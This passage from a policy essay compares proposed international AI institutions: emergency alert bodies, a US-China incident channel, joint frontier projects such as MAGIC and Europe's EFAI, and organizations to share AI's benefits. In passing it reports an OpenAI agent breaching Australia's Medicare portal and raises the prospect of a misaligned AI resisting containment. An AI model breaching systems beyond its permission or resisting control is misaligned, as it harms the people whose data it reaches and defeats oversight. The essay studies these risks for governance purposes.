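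**Ending the emergency.** WHO recommendations lapse after three months unless the director-general renews them. The director-general ends an emergency after taking the committee's advice. The Covid-19 emergency lasted from January 2020 to May 2023. Some AI emergencies would be very hard to end. If somebody stole and copied a model, for example, no authority could confirm that it had found every copy.

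### The few proposals

Political scientist Ian Bremmer and DeepMind cofounder Mustafa Suleyman proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board in 2023, with the Financial Stability Board as one of its models. It would have coordinated national regulators and international standard-setting bodies to keep the world stable as AI rapidly changed it. It would also have helped stop technology companies from moving to the country with the weakest rules. According to *International AI Institutions*, it might also have governed open-source AI and censored uploads of highly dangerous models. The power to censor uploads fits an enforcement agency better. In general, the board would have focused more on preventing crises and managing long-term instability than on the first hours of an incident.

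Gutierrez proposed a more definite alert system as part of a multilateral initiative against large-scale harms from AI. Member states would decide by supermajority. A permanent secretariat, supported by an outside board of experts, would collect information through a network and could issue "red notice" alerts about dangerous AI systems. Developers could contest a notice before an arbitration board, where member states could also bring complaints. A right of appeal makes sense because a mistaken alert could ruin a company. In an emergency, though, the alert would have to go out before the hearing to be of any use.

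Interpol's orange notices may be a better model than the one Gutierrez chose. They warn of an event, object or process that poses a serious and imminent threat to public safety. An out-of-control AI system is more like that kind of threat than like a fugitive.

Chesterman proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, modelled on the IAEA, with early notification as one of its tasks. It would also write safety standards, share information about "rogue" systems and develop the forensic skill to identify who was responsible for them. The forensic work is the most direct answer to the problem of assessing the cause. He wanted the agency to focus narrowly on two dangers: lethal weapons without meaningful human control, and systems that people might be unable to control or contain.

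Maas and Villalobos also mention proposals that cover part of the job. Mulgan and others wanted a standardized global database of AI incidents as part of an AI observatory. Sepasspour suggested a unit within an existing standards organization, inspired partly by the UN food agency's early-warning system for food safety. Scharre, Horowitz, Khan and others discussed an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement for military systems, with the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union as its precedent. It was meant to keep an accident involving an autonomous weapon from looking like a deliberate attack. The agreement needed no organization, and it is probably the early idea closest to what the United States and China discussed in 2026.

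### Would a response come too late?

The review's main objection is that an emergency body would respond to dangerous systems after they were deployed instead of preventing their deployment. Governments might find it very difficult to agree on and carry out countermeasures, or might be far too slow to stop a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

The WHO's record gives this objection some support. The WHO declared the West African Ebola epidemic an emergency in August 2014, about five months after Guinea reported the outbreak. Some AI incidents could leave too little time for any committee to meet. American and Chinese security experts warned in September 2026 that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style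 safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

But the objection applies mainly to the later steps. A duty to notify, like the one in the 1986 convention, takes effect without a vote or a declaration, and a contact point staffed around the clock can pass on a warning within minutes. Even a late warning can help if the same model runs in many countries, because governments that have not yet had an incident can look for the fault. The objection is strongest against relying on an emergency body to contain a very capable AI system that is resisting, but it is a weak argument against having a warning system.

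### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

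If the United States and Australia had both joined a convention on AI incidents modelled on the nuclear one, the US government would have had to tell Australia about the breach as soon as it knew. But it might not have known, because a treaty between states does not by itself require a company to tell its government anything. Nuclear notification works because governments license reactors and require their operators to report accidents. An AI convention would need national laws that did the same for developers.

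The reporting threshold would also have mattered. Under a test like the nuclear convention's, American officials could have argued that an incident with minor effects was not significant enough to report. The WHO's approach would probably have required a report. An AI agent entering a foreign government's health data is unusual and crosses a border, so the answers to questions about both would have been yes, however small the damage.

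Notification would not have prevented the breach, but it could have given Australian officials up to about three months more to check which records the agent had reached, repair the portal and search other government systems for similar intrusions. They would have gained less time if OpenAI had been slow to discover the breach. Because the effects were minor, earlier notice would probably have prevented little harm. The larger benefit is that Australia could have judged for itself in June or July how serious the incident was. If the convention had required a general alert, other governments could also have checked their own portals.

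### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The closest thing to an international AI alarm in late 2026 is a channel that the United States and China have agreed to set up. It grew out of President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May. On May 19, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* noted that Washington had issued no matching statement.

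The two governments had tried once before, with an AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame a mismatch between the technical experts sent by the United States and the political and foreign policy officials sent by China. Asia Society thinks the American team was also mostly generalists. Both accounts suggest that a new channel needs people at each end who understand frontier models.

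Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20 and told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Sedensky's *Bessent* (2026). Chinese state media said only that the two had discussed AI issues. The talks did not cover chip export controls, and Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's commerce ministry later called this round the first dialogue on AI and described it as part of the two countries' trade consultations, as Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

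China accepted within a week. After Xi's state visit to Washington, each government published its own account, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. In almost the same words, the governments wrote that they had set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, would hold the next exchange by or in November, and would establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The only striking difference is that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where China wrote AI. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

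The agreement to have a channel is well documented, but by early December there was no public sign that the channel was working. When the United States first proposed it, TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026) noted that nobody had explained which agencies would run it or what would trigger an alert. In a November 10 speech reported by *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent still spoke of it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. He expected the coming meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue, and he expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing models before release.

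Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week. Afterwards, Bessent singled out a different result, an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's account of his remarks, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention the incident channel. The two presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

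Of the four conditions for filling a role, the channel does best on participation, since it would connect the two countries with most of the world's AI computing power. Its mandate covers notification, but neither government has said publicly that it covers a shared assessment of causes or a joint response. A notification channel needs little money or power, but it does need officials who can answer at any hour, an agreed threshold for notification and a way to get information from companies. Neither government has announced any of these, and the channel has not opened, so it does not yet fill even the notification part of the role.

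Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, one of the experts behind the September warning, proposed a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. A government could use it to explain that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation before the other side treated it as an attack. But Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has questioned how useful the existing US-China military line is, because Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected Chinese spy balloon in February 2023. She thinks nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has decided on a response, which can take days or longer. If she is right, a hotline could still deliver a warning quickly, but the reply might come too late to calm a crisis.

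Asia Society describes another difficulty, which it calls the expertise-authority gap. In both countries, the people who know how to test frontier models mostly lack the power to make decisions, and those with the power lack the technical knowledge, so an alert might reach someone who cannot judge it or cannot act on it. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most experience of testing such models for the government, but it isn't a regulator and its arrangements with companies are voluntary. The Treasury leads the talks with a small staff and has done little work on AI. China has several ministries with a stake in the subject but no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks.

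Even so, the agreement went further than some specialists had expected. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander had rejected the analyst Paul Triolo's suggestion that the dialogue might produce a crisis management mechanism with agreed red lines, which they thought was too much to hope for in the next phase. They recommended regular exchanges between technical experts, perhaps with a promise to get in touch if something urgent happened. The September agreement is closer to that promise than to Triolo's mechanism, but it came less than three months later and had the backing of both presidents.

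The channel leaves out every other country. If it had existed in June, it would not have required anyone to warn Australia about the Medicare breach, in which an American company's agent entered the systems of an American ally. It also has no announced role for the companies that would usually be the first to know about an incident.

### Reporting in the EU, the G7 and the OECD

Several other arrangements collect information about AI incidents. The table sets them beside the planned channel.

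| Arrangement | Who reports | Who receives the report | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China channel, agreed September 2026 | Either government | The other government | Terms not public |
| EU AI Act | Companies with the most capable general-purpose models | European Commission and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes |
| G7 code of conduct for AI developers, 2023 | Companies | Other companies, governments and researchers | No |
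| OECD incidents monitor | No one; it gathers news reports | The public | No |

Europe has the strongest reporting duty. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, along with possible remedies, without undue delay. Under a voluntary code of practice from 2025, signatories should send a first report within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. If the Medicare portal had been in Europe and the breach had counted as serious, a signatory would have had five days to report it.

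The G7 code asks developers to work towards sharing information about incidents, but it sets no deadline or threshold. The OECD's monitor is useful for studying trends, but it cannot give early warning of incidents that journalists have not yet discovered. These include breaches that companies have kept secret, which governments would most want to hear about. In 2025 the OECD also published a common format for incident reports, which could save an emergency body some work in grading incidents if governments adopted it.

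None of these arrangements requires governments worldwide to warn one another. The European Commission comes closest to having the information for such a warning, because companies must report to it, but the AI Act does not require it to alert countries outside the EU.

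## A joint project to build frontier AI

In a joint frontier project, several states would build AI themselves, whereas an enforcement agency or an emergency body would deal with AI that companies build. Supporters use the phrase "CERN for AI" for three very different designs: an open research centre that would train large models and give them away, a safety project that would mostly study companies' models, and a single guarded laboratory with a worldwide monopoly on the most advanced AI. Two people who both support a CERN for AI may therefore disagree about whether its models should be public at all.

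### An open research centre

According to *International AI Institutions*, Philipp Slusallek, scientific director of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, wanted a very transparent organization in which participants would share data and knowledge freely. In its petition *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023), LAION, a network that publishes open datasets and models, called on the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia to pay for a supercomputing centre with at least 100,000 of the best AI chips. Experts from the research community would run the machines, and elected institutions in the member countries would oversee them. Researchers would train models like GPT-4 there and publish them. Small companies could then adapt the models to their own needs, and scientists could examine the training data. The petition collected 3,627 signatures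 between March and June 2023.

LAION proposed that the centre have special laboratories for risky work, with graded security levels like those of biological laboratories. But it also wanted the results of safety research to be open to the public. It opposed slowing AI development because it thought a slowdown would push the work underground, so it proposed no ban on development outside the centre. The main weakness of this design is that nobody can recall a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The centre would have to decide before each release whether the model was safe enough, and the petition set no test for that.

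Other proposals differed on who should belong. Researchers at Stanford proposed a multilateral institute for the United States and like-minded allies, while Kemp and others wanted a UN AI Research Organization. Fischer and Wenger suggested that like-minded states should start a neutral research hub and eventually open it to everyone. If a centre publishes its models, outsiders get them too, so membership mainly determines who pays and who chooses the research.

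### A joint safety project

The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues proposed would not need to build frontier models, because companies would give it access to theirs while keeping ownership of them. It would have a lot of computing power and many engineers of its own. Unlike CERN and ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France, it would include companies and civil society groups as well as governments. Ho and colleagues expected the American and British governments and the leading AI laboratories to start it.

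Safety researchers can look for dangerous capabilities by sending questions to a model that stays on the company's servers. They need a model's weights to study how it works internally, but they can often use an older, less sensitive model. The project could therefore do much of its work without holding the newest systems. It would publish its safety findings, and it might encourage countries to join by licensing commercially valuable inventions cheaply to members.

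### A project with a monopoly

The idea of an international monopoly comes from early nuclear diplomacy. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. The plan would have created an Atomic Development Authority to own or manage all nuclear activities that could threaten world security, and to license states to carry out safer ones. It drew on a report by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, which doubted that inspection alone would work because inspectors would have had to guess what each country intended to do with its reactors. If only the authority could run dangerous plants, any other such plant would be a violation, whatever its owner's intentions. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place. States founded the IAEA more than a decade later.

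Daniel Dewey's idea for an international AI monopoly was similar. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a much more detailed version in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. Their consortium would be the only organization in the world allowed to train a model with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP. Member states would track advanced chips, stop exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out, and order cloud companies to block larger training runs. Specialized AI, such as systems that read medical scans, would remain legal. As in 1946, enforcers would not have to judge anyone's intentions, because any large training run outside the consortium would be illegal.

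The consortium would work at one site without an internet connection. Its scientists would work in separate compartments and undergo background checks and monitoring of their private lives. They could go to prison for leaking secrets, and could not take similar jobs after they left. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested putting the site in a neutral country such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. The Acheson-Lilienthal report was more cautious about location, and proposed spreading nuclear plants among several countries so that no state could gain a decisive advantage by seizing the ones on its territory. With a single AI site, the host country or an invader could take everything at once. Hausenloy and colleagues also considered a network of fewer than ten laboratories, but noted that this would make security and control harder.

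The consortium would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs that people could understand and whose limits they could predict, rather than try to build the most powerful AI as quickly as possible. It would move on to more capable models only after proving the earlier ones safe, and would otherwise wait for a breakthrough. Members would first receive scientific results, for example in medicine, and later a share of the economic gains. Every country could join the ban, but only a carefully chosen group of researchers would work on the most advanced systems.

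A related paper, *Taking control* (2023), proposes that the consortium also be responsible for preventing anyone else from illegally developing advanced AI. The only organization allowed to build advanced AI would then help enforce the ban on others, and it would have an obvious interest in interpreting that ban broadly.

| | LAION's open centre | AI Safety Project | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members contribute | Public money | Money and experts; companies give access to models | Money, and national bans on large training runs |
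| Location of the computing power | A public supercomputing centre | Not specified | One isolated site, perhaps in Singapore |
| Who holds the models | Anyone who wants them | The companies that built them | The consortium |
| Security | Graded levels for risky research | Restricted access and internal review | Similar to a nuclear weapons facility |
| What it releases | Models, training data and research | Safety findings | Results that it has checked, shared among members |
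| Outside development | Allowed | Allowed | Banned above about 10²⁴ FLOP |

### Could a joint project still reach the frontier?

CERN is a misleading guide to the cost. Its annual budget is a little over a billion Swiss francs, while LAION estimated that its 100,000 chips would cost about $5 billion, or several years of CERN's budget. A machine that size would have been extraordinary in 2023, but in 2024 Elon Musk's xAI assembled 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at one site in Memphis in about four months. In January 2026 Meta forecast capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for the year, at least 60 times what CERN spends. That comparison exaggerates the cost of frontier AI because some of the money goes to Meta's advertising and social media businesses, but even a quarter of it would be at least 15 times CERN's budget.

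More recent proposals have larger budgets. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, estimated that a European CERN for AI would need €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. It would have one central hub for researchers and one to five separate computing hubs. CFG wants the project to be open where that is responsible and secret where necessary. Tiers of membership would let other countries join without seeing the most sensitive technology. The plan is a compromise between LAION's openness and MAGIC's secrecy, and it does not include MAGIC's ban.

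Rich countries could afford much more than this. The EU's economy produces about €18 trillion a year, so a project costing €100 billion a year would take less than 1% of it. Besides money, the project would need chips, which mostly come from American designers, and researchers who know the leading companies' unpublished methods. It would also have to move quickly. ITER's members signed their agreement in 2006 and hoped to start the reactor about ten years later, but now expect research to begin in 2034. A joint AI project with a delay like that could not compete, because its planned hardware would be obsolete before it was running.

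If the American government joined a project with one of the leading companies as a partner, the project could start at the frontier by using the company's models. A group of other countries would have to catch up, and so far none has offered enough money to make that likely. Under MAGIC, nobody else could legally train larger models, so the consortium would not have to outspend Meta or anyone else. The leading states would have to enforce this ban on their own companies, and Hausenloy and colleagues said they had not examined whether that was politically feasible.

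### Leaks, staff and control

In 2023, Maas and Villalobos found few sustained criticisms of joint research projects in general. The main ones were about secrecy, staff and whether the work had a clear enough goal.

Leaks are a problem for every design except a completely open one. Participants in the AI Safety Project might copy a model's weights, imitate the model by studying its answers, or learn enough about its training to reproduce it. Ho and colleagues would limit this by dividing up information and reviewing research before publication. Researchers at MAGIC might find a way to get the same abilities from a smaller model that is easier to control. If the method leaked, somebody could apply it to the largest models and make them far more powerful. The consortium would therefore have to vet even its safety research before sharing it with scientists in member countries.

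Hausenloy and colleagues cited the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that large projects can keep secrets. It is a poor example for their purposes because, although the project stayed secret from the public, Klaus Fuchs and other spies gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the bomb. The Manhattan Project was also a wartime effort run by close allies, while MAGIC would ideally include both the United States and China.

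A joint project might also draw safety researchers away from the companies, leaving fewer people to watch over the most dangerous models. Ho and colleagues suggested letting researchers hold positions at both. That seems reasonable for a safety project, if the companies agree. The objection hardly applies to a project with a monopoly, since the companies would no longer be building frontier models.

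Kaushik and Korda argued that a Manhattan Project for AI safety was infeasible because the original had one goal, whereas AI researchers have thousands of different ideas about what safety means and how to achieve it. CERN's model partly answers this objection, because CERN runs many experiments at once and rival teams use the same accelerator to check each other's results. An AI centre could similarly share its computers among competing approaches. Charlotte Stix proposed something similar for Europe, with a central headquarters and a network of laboratories that would do most of the research. This arrangement would not help MAGIC very much, because the consortium would eventually have to decide which design was safe enough to make more powerful. Hausenloy and colleagues conceded that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than a centralized one.

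The most serious concern about a monopoly is that whoever controlled the consortium would control what might be the most important technology in the world, and there would be no competitor to turn to if the consortium behaved badly. *Taking control* argues that it would bring advanced AI under democratic oversight. That would be better than control by a few companies if the oversight worked, but Hausenloy and colleagues did not explain how members would vote or how they could remove bad leaders.

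Later work has looked for precedents that deal with this better. In 2025 William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, of the research organization Forethought, suggested Intelsat, the international consortium that built the first global system of communications satellites. The United States and ten other countries founded it in 1964. Members voted according to their investment, and the American company Comsat began with about 61% of the vote. The United States therefore kept control of a technology it led in, while its partners got access to the satellites and part ownership. Intelsat's first satellite was in orbit within a year. By 1973 it had about 80 members, and its permanent rules capped any member's vote at 40%.

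Intelsat is a good counterexample to the claim that international projects must be slow, and it suggests why a leading country might agree to share. It is a weaker answer to the worry about power, because an AI project modeled on it would begin under American control, and other countries would have to trust the United States to give up its majority later, when the technology might be much more valuable. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a rival, Intersputnik. This did little harm because two satellite networks can coexist, but two rival frontier AI projects would still be racing each other.

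### Europe's new laboratory

The closest thing to a joint frontier project began only on December 2, 2026, when Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris. They will combine public computing power with private investment to create a research laboratory, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). It will be a non-profit, and private partners have promised €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026).

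Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and an expected opening in the second quarter of 2027. CFG estimated that the first three years of a CERN for AI would cost about thirty times as much.

The laboratory may have 100 million chip-hours a year, a figure from Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), a machine-written summary of a French news report. That would equal about 11,400 chips running continuously, a little over a tenth of what LAION asked for in 2023. If they were all H100s working at 40% of their theoretical speed, they could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, nearly four times what Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. That would be enough for a large model, but only if the laboratory used the whole year's supply on one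 training run and kept nothing for experiments.

EFAI plans to study new kinds of AI, including models of the physical world, rather than compete mainly on size. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* gives similar priorities for a planned European Frontier AI initiative that closely resembles EFAI. CFG argued that that initiative's non-profit form would let researchers take risks that companies avoid, without pressure to release products. The laboratory would hand successful ventures to private investors. Studying new kinds of AI is probably the most sensible strategy for a project with a small budget. It could work if somebody finds a method that needs far less computing power, but larger companies can look for such methods too, and could quickly copy one that EFAI published.

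EFAI comes closer to meeting the condition about its mandate than the other three conditions for filling a role, because its founders want it to do frontier research. It does not yet have the money to build frontier models, its work has not begun, and neither the United States nor China takes part. Their absence is less damaging than it would be for an enforcement agency, because an open laboratory can publish useful research whoever its members are, and CERN has done well without the United States as a full member. But EFAI will lack the experience of the companies that build the strongest models.

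Other European schemes have more money or more members, but do different jobs. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a partnership of the Commission, 35 states and industry groups, has a budget of around €7 billion for 2021 to 2027 to build supercomputers for many kinds of science. The EU is also planning up to seven AI "gigafactories", large computing centres for AI. When the Commission announced the plan in 2025, it expected each to have around 100,000 advanced chips, as many as LAION's whole facility, and its president, Ursula von der Leyen, compared the plan to a CERN for AI. The comparison is loose, because companies will lead the gigafactories and anyone who trains a model there would not be working for a joint project. The Commission describes the centres' purpose as giving researchers, businesses and public bodies access to computing power.

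The EU opened bidding for the gigafactories in July 2026 and hopes to raise more than €30 billion, with up to €10 billion from public funds and at least €20 billion from private investors, according to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* (2026). But Stan (2026) reported in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* that only about €1 billion had been committed at that point, and that the chips would still be American.

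*Europe's billion-euro offensive* (Krempl, 2026) reports that 19 EU countries began a separate industrial AI project in September, worth more than €10 billion and meant for European industrial technology in general. The EU's research institute for AI in science, RAISE, is much smaller. It started with €107 million, according to *Europe funds AI science institute to close gap with US and China* (Jones, 2025), and operates as a distributed network instead of a single laboratory. CERN itself has signed a statement of intent with the French company Mistral to train a model on billions of simulated particle collisions, but the model is for physics and the partners gave no budget, according to *CERN and Mistral plan an AI foundation model for particle physics* (Constantin, 2026).

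### Middle powers and safety institutes

Some authors would like a project with members beyond Europe. They often speak of middle powers, countries such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom that have considerable resources but cannot compete on their own with the United States or China. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that these countries could keep some technological independence by working together. In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urged the United Kingdom to help bring them together. Canada and Germany already have an AI alliance, which a Canadian minister promoted at a conference in September, according to *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like* (Hogg, 2026).

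The petition *AI That Works for You* proposes the most ambitious plan, a fund open to European countries, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and other partners. Governments would contribute $100–200 billion and attract enough private money to bring the total to $300–600 billion. The fund would pay for data centres and a CERN for AI, among other things. Unlike EFAI, it would be large enough to compete with a leading company for several years. The plan is still only a petition, and governments would have to agree to spend at least a hundred times what EFAI has raised.

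The AI Safety Project has a different substitute, the national institutes that test frontier models. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a joint test of Llama 3.1 before the institutes' international network began. Britain and Canada renewed their own partnership in October 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they agreed to share information on frontier AI risks and to explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges.

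This cooperation covers a useful part of what Ho and colleagues proposed. It also avoids some problems of a central project, because each institute can protect the secrets companies share with it. But the institutes mostly evaluate models, while the AI Safety Project would also have invented ways to make them safer, with a shared staff and its own large supply of computing power. The British and Canadian institutes are still only exploring whether to coordinate their tests.

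## An organization to share AI's benefits

Most countries will never build frontier AI, either through their own companies or in a joint project. In 2024 the UN Advisory Body noted that developing countries hosted none of the 100 most powerful computing clusters capable of training large AI models. A benefit-distribution organization would share some of the gains from AI with countries that don't build it. Few governments object to sharing in principle, but they disagree about what to share and whether recipient countries should have to accept rules in return.

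### What there is to share

Suppose a health ministry in a poor country wants to use AI to read chest X-rays. It needs a model, computers to run it, reliable electricity, staff who can tell when the model is wrong, and perhaps local scans to adapt it. A free copy of the model would meet only the first of these needs. The proposals offer to meet different needs, and the provider keeps more control over some kinds of help than others.

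| What is shared | What a recipient can do with it | Can the provider take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Buy whatever it lacks most | It can only stop future payments |
| Compute | Train or run models | Easily if the chips are in a foreign data centre, hardly at all if the recipient owns them |
| Hosted access | Use a model over the internet | Yes, at any time |
| Model weights | Run and change the model on its own machines | No |
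| Training | Build up its own experts and regulators | No, though the experts may emigrate |
| A share of profits | Spend it like other income | It depends on the contract |

Sharing profits is the most speculative of these ideas. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. In its illustrative schedule, a company would give 1% of any annual profit above 0.1% of the world's economic output, with much higher rates for profits on a scale no company has ever approached. World output is more than $110 trillion a year, so a company making $200 billion would owe less than $1 billion. Such a promise is easy to make early, when nobody knows which companies will earn these profits, but it provides no money until one of them does.

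### Aid or a bargain

Advocates of distribution cite two precedents that work on different principles. Gavi, founded in 2000, helps pay for vaccines in countries whose income per person is below a set level. These countries pay part of the cost, and their share rises as they grow richer. Gavi expects them to run competent vaccination programmes, but doesn't ask them to give anything up in return. It depends on donors, who in 2025 pledged more than $9 billion towards a five-year target of $11.9 billion.

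Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept safeguards, and in return they get help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology. The IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan is an example of conditional access. It holds enough low-enriched uranium to fuel a large reactor, and a country whose normal supply has failed can buy from it at market prices if its safeguards are in order. Countries can get some of this help without joining the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it, but they belong to the IAEA and can take part in its technical programmes.

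Whether to attach conditions to sharing AI depends partly on what is being shared. Demanding inspections from a country that only wanted to train its civil servants would make little sense. Conditions are more reasonable for a large supply of chips or a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the recipient could do serious harm with them. Conditions must also be enforceable. A provider can cut off hosted access if a country breaks its promises, but a country that already has the model's weights can ignore any complaint.

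Vaccine programs also show how scarcity can hinder sharing. COVAX, the scheme that Gavi helped to run during the Covid-19 pandemic, hoped to deliver about two billion doses by the end of 2021. It did not ship its billionth until January 2022, largely because rich countries had bought so much of the early supply. Advanced chips have been scarce too, and an organization with a modest budget would be bidding for them against the world's largest companies.

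### When a leader gains by sharing

A country may also share technology out of self-interest. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager asked when a country that leads in a dangerous technology would do better by sharing it with a rival that is behind. They were concerned about a race in which both sides cut corners on safety, the winner gets most of the benefits, and everyone bears the risk. The leader might offer its rival some of the technology in return for leaving the race, much as nuclear states offered reactors to states that agreed not to build nuclear weapons.

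They found that such a deal is easier when the laggard is far behind, which they called the "Hopeless Laggard effect". A country with little chance of winning gives up little by stopping, so the leader can satisfy it with a small offer and keep its lead.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Winning the race is worth 100. If both countries race, there is a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If the laggard stops, the leader can be more careful and the risk falls to 5%. The leader offers the laggard technology now and a share of the 100 later. If the laggard takes the technology and races anyway, it loses the later share but has a better chance of winning than it had before.

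| | Distant laggard | Close laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Laggard's chance of winning without a deal | 10% | 40% |
| Laggard's chance if it takes the technology and cheats | 15% | 60% |
| Value of racing to the leader, without a deal | 72 | 48 |
| Value of cheating to the laggard | 12 | 48 |
| Smallest share that keeps the laggard honest | about 13 | about 51 |
| Largest share that the leader would offer | about 24 | about 49 |

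The leader's 72 in the first column is an 80% chance of avoiding disaster, times a 90% chance of winning, times 100. If it offers the distant laggard a share of 20, it can expect 95% of the remaining 80, or 76, so it gains. The laggard can expect 19, compared with 12 from cheating and 8 from racing without a deal. No share works with the close laggard, because it would need at least 51 to keep its word and the leader would rather race than give up more than 49.

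In the close race, a deal fails because the laggard could cheat. If inspectors could reliably catch a laggard that kept racing, it would settle for about 34, and both countries would gain from a deal. The deal therefore needs an organization like the IAEA as well as a willing leader.

The argument fits the world of 2026 awkwardly. The United States would benefit most from restraint by China, but China's best models are only months behind the American ones, so it looks much more like the close laggard. Kenya or Laos would be easy to satisfy, but neither is racing, so a promise from them to stay out would hardly reduce the danger. A leading country therefore has little safety reason to share with them, though it may have other reasons to help, such as gaining customers and diplomatic support. Both Washington and Beijing now help such countries on terms that reflect those other reasons.

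### The Frontier AI Collaborative

Ho and colleagues proposed the fullest design of 2023, the Frontier AI Collaborative, which would be a partnership of governments and companies. It could buy access to frontier models from their developers, pay for new systems that companies had little commercial reason to make, or develop its own. It would pass the benefits to countries that the market was likely to neglect. Ho and colleagues compared it with Gavi, the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, and the IAEA's fuel bank, which holds a sensitive technology on behalf of others.

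The Collaborative's second possible purpose was to put advanced AI under the control of a broad coalition. Members could use it to defend themselves against misused or badly designed AI without relying on another country's goodwill. This purpose requires much more capable systems than reading X-rays does.

Its main difficulty is that the same access can spread dangerous capabilities. Frontier models are general-purpose, so a model that helps a country find weaknesses in its own hospital computers can also help it break into someone else's. Ho and colleagues thought this problem would be worst for the second purpose, because a system able to protect against dangerous AI would probably be dangerous itself if stolen or misused. They suggested strict security for model weights and a clear mandate that all members understood. They also thought it might be necessary to exclude states likely to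 use AI for aggression, or to admit only states that had joined a system of AI rules.

That last suggestion would change the Collaborative from an organization like Gavi into one like the IAEA, and make it depend on an enforcement agency that nobody has built. A cautious version could avoid this by offering only hosted access to models with safeguards, along with specialized tools for farming, medicine and teaching. This would be much less risky, but members would still depend on whoever ran the servers.

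Ho and colleagues also doubted that expanding access to AI would be an effective way to promote development. Poor countries face much bigger obstacles to using AI than a lack of models, and the Collaborative would have to spend heavily on education, infrastructure and local businesses. A government with a limited aid budget might reasonably prefer to build power lines. For ordinary uses of AI, the case for doubt has probably grown stronger since 2023 because anyone can now download capable models, though the shortage of chips and skills remains.

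### The UN's fund and its network

In September 2024, the UN Advisory Body made two proposals for sharing AI's benefits, both more modest than the Collaborative. A Global Fund for AI, run by an independent board, would collect money and in-kind help from governments, companies and others. It would pay for shared computing power, data sets, testing tools and models suited to development goals. The fund was meant to set a minimum level of access, and the advisory body did not expect it to make every country a serious AI developer. A capacity development network would link training centres around the world. It would teach public officials how to govern AI and give researchers and social entrepreneurs access to trainers, data and some computing power.

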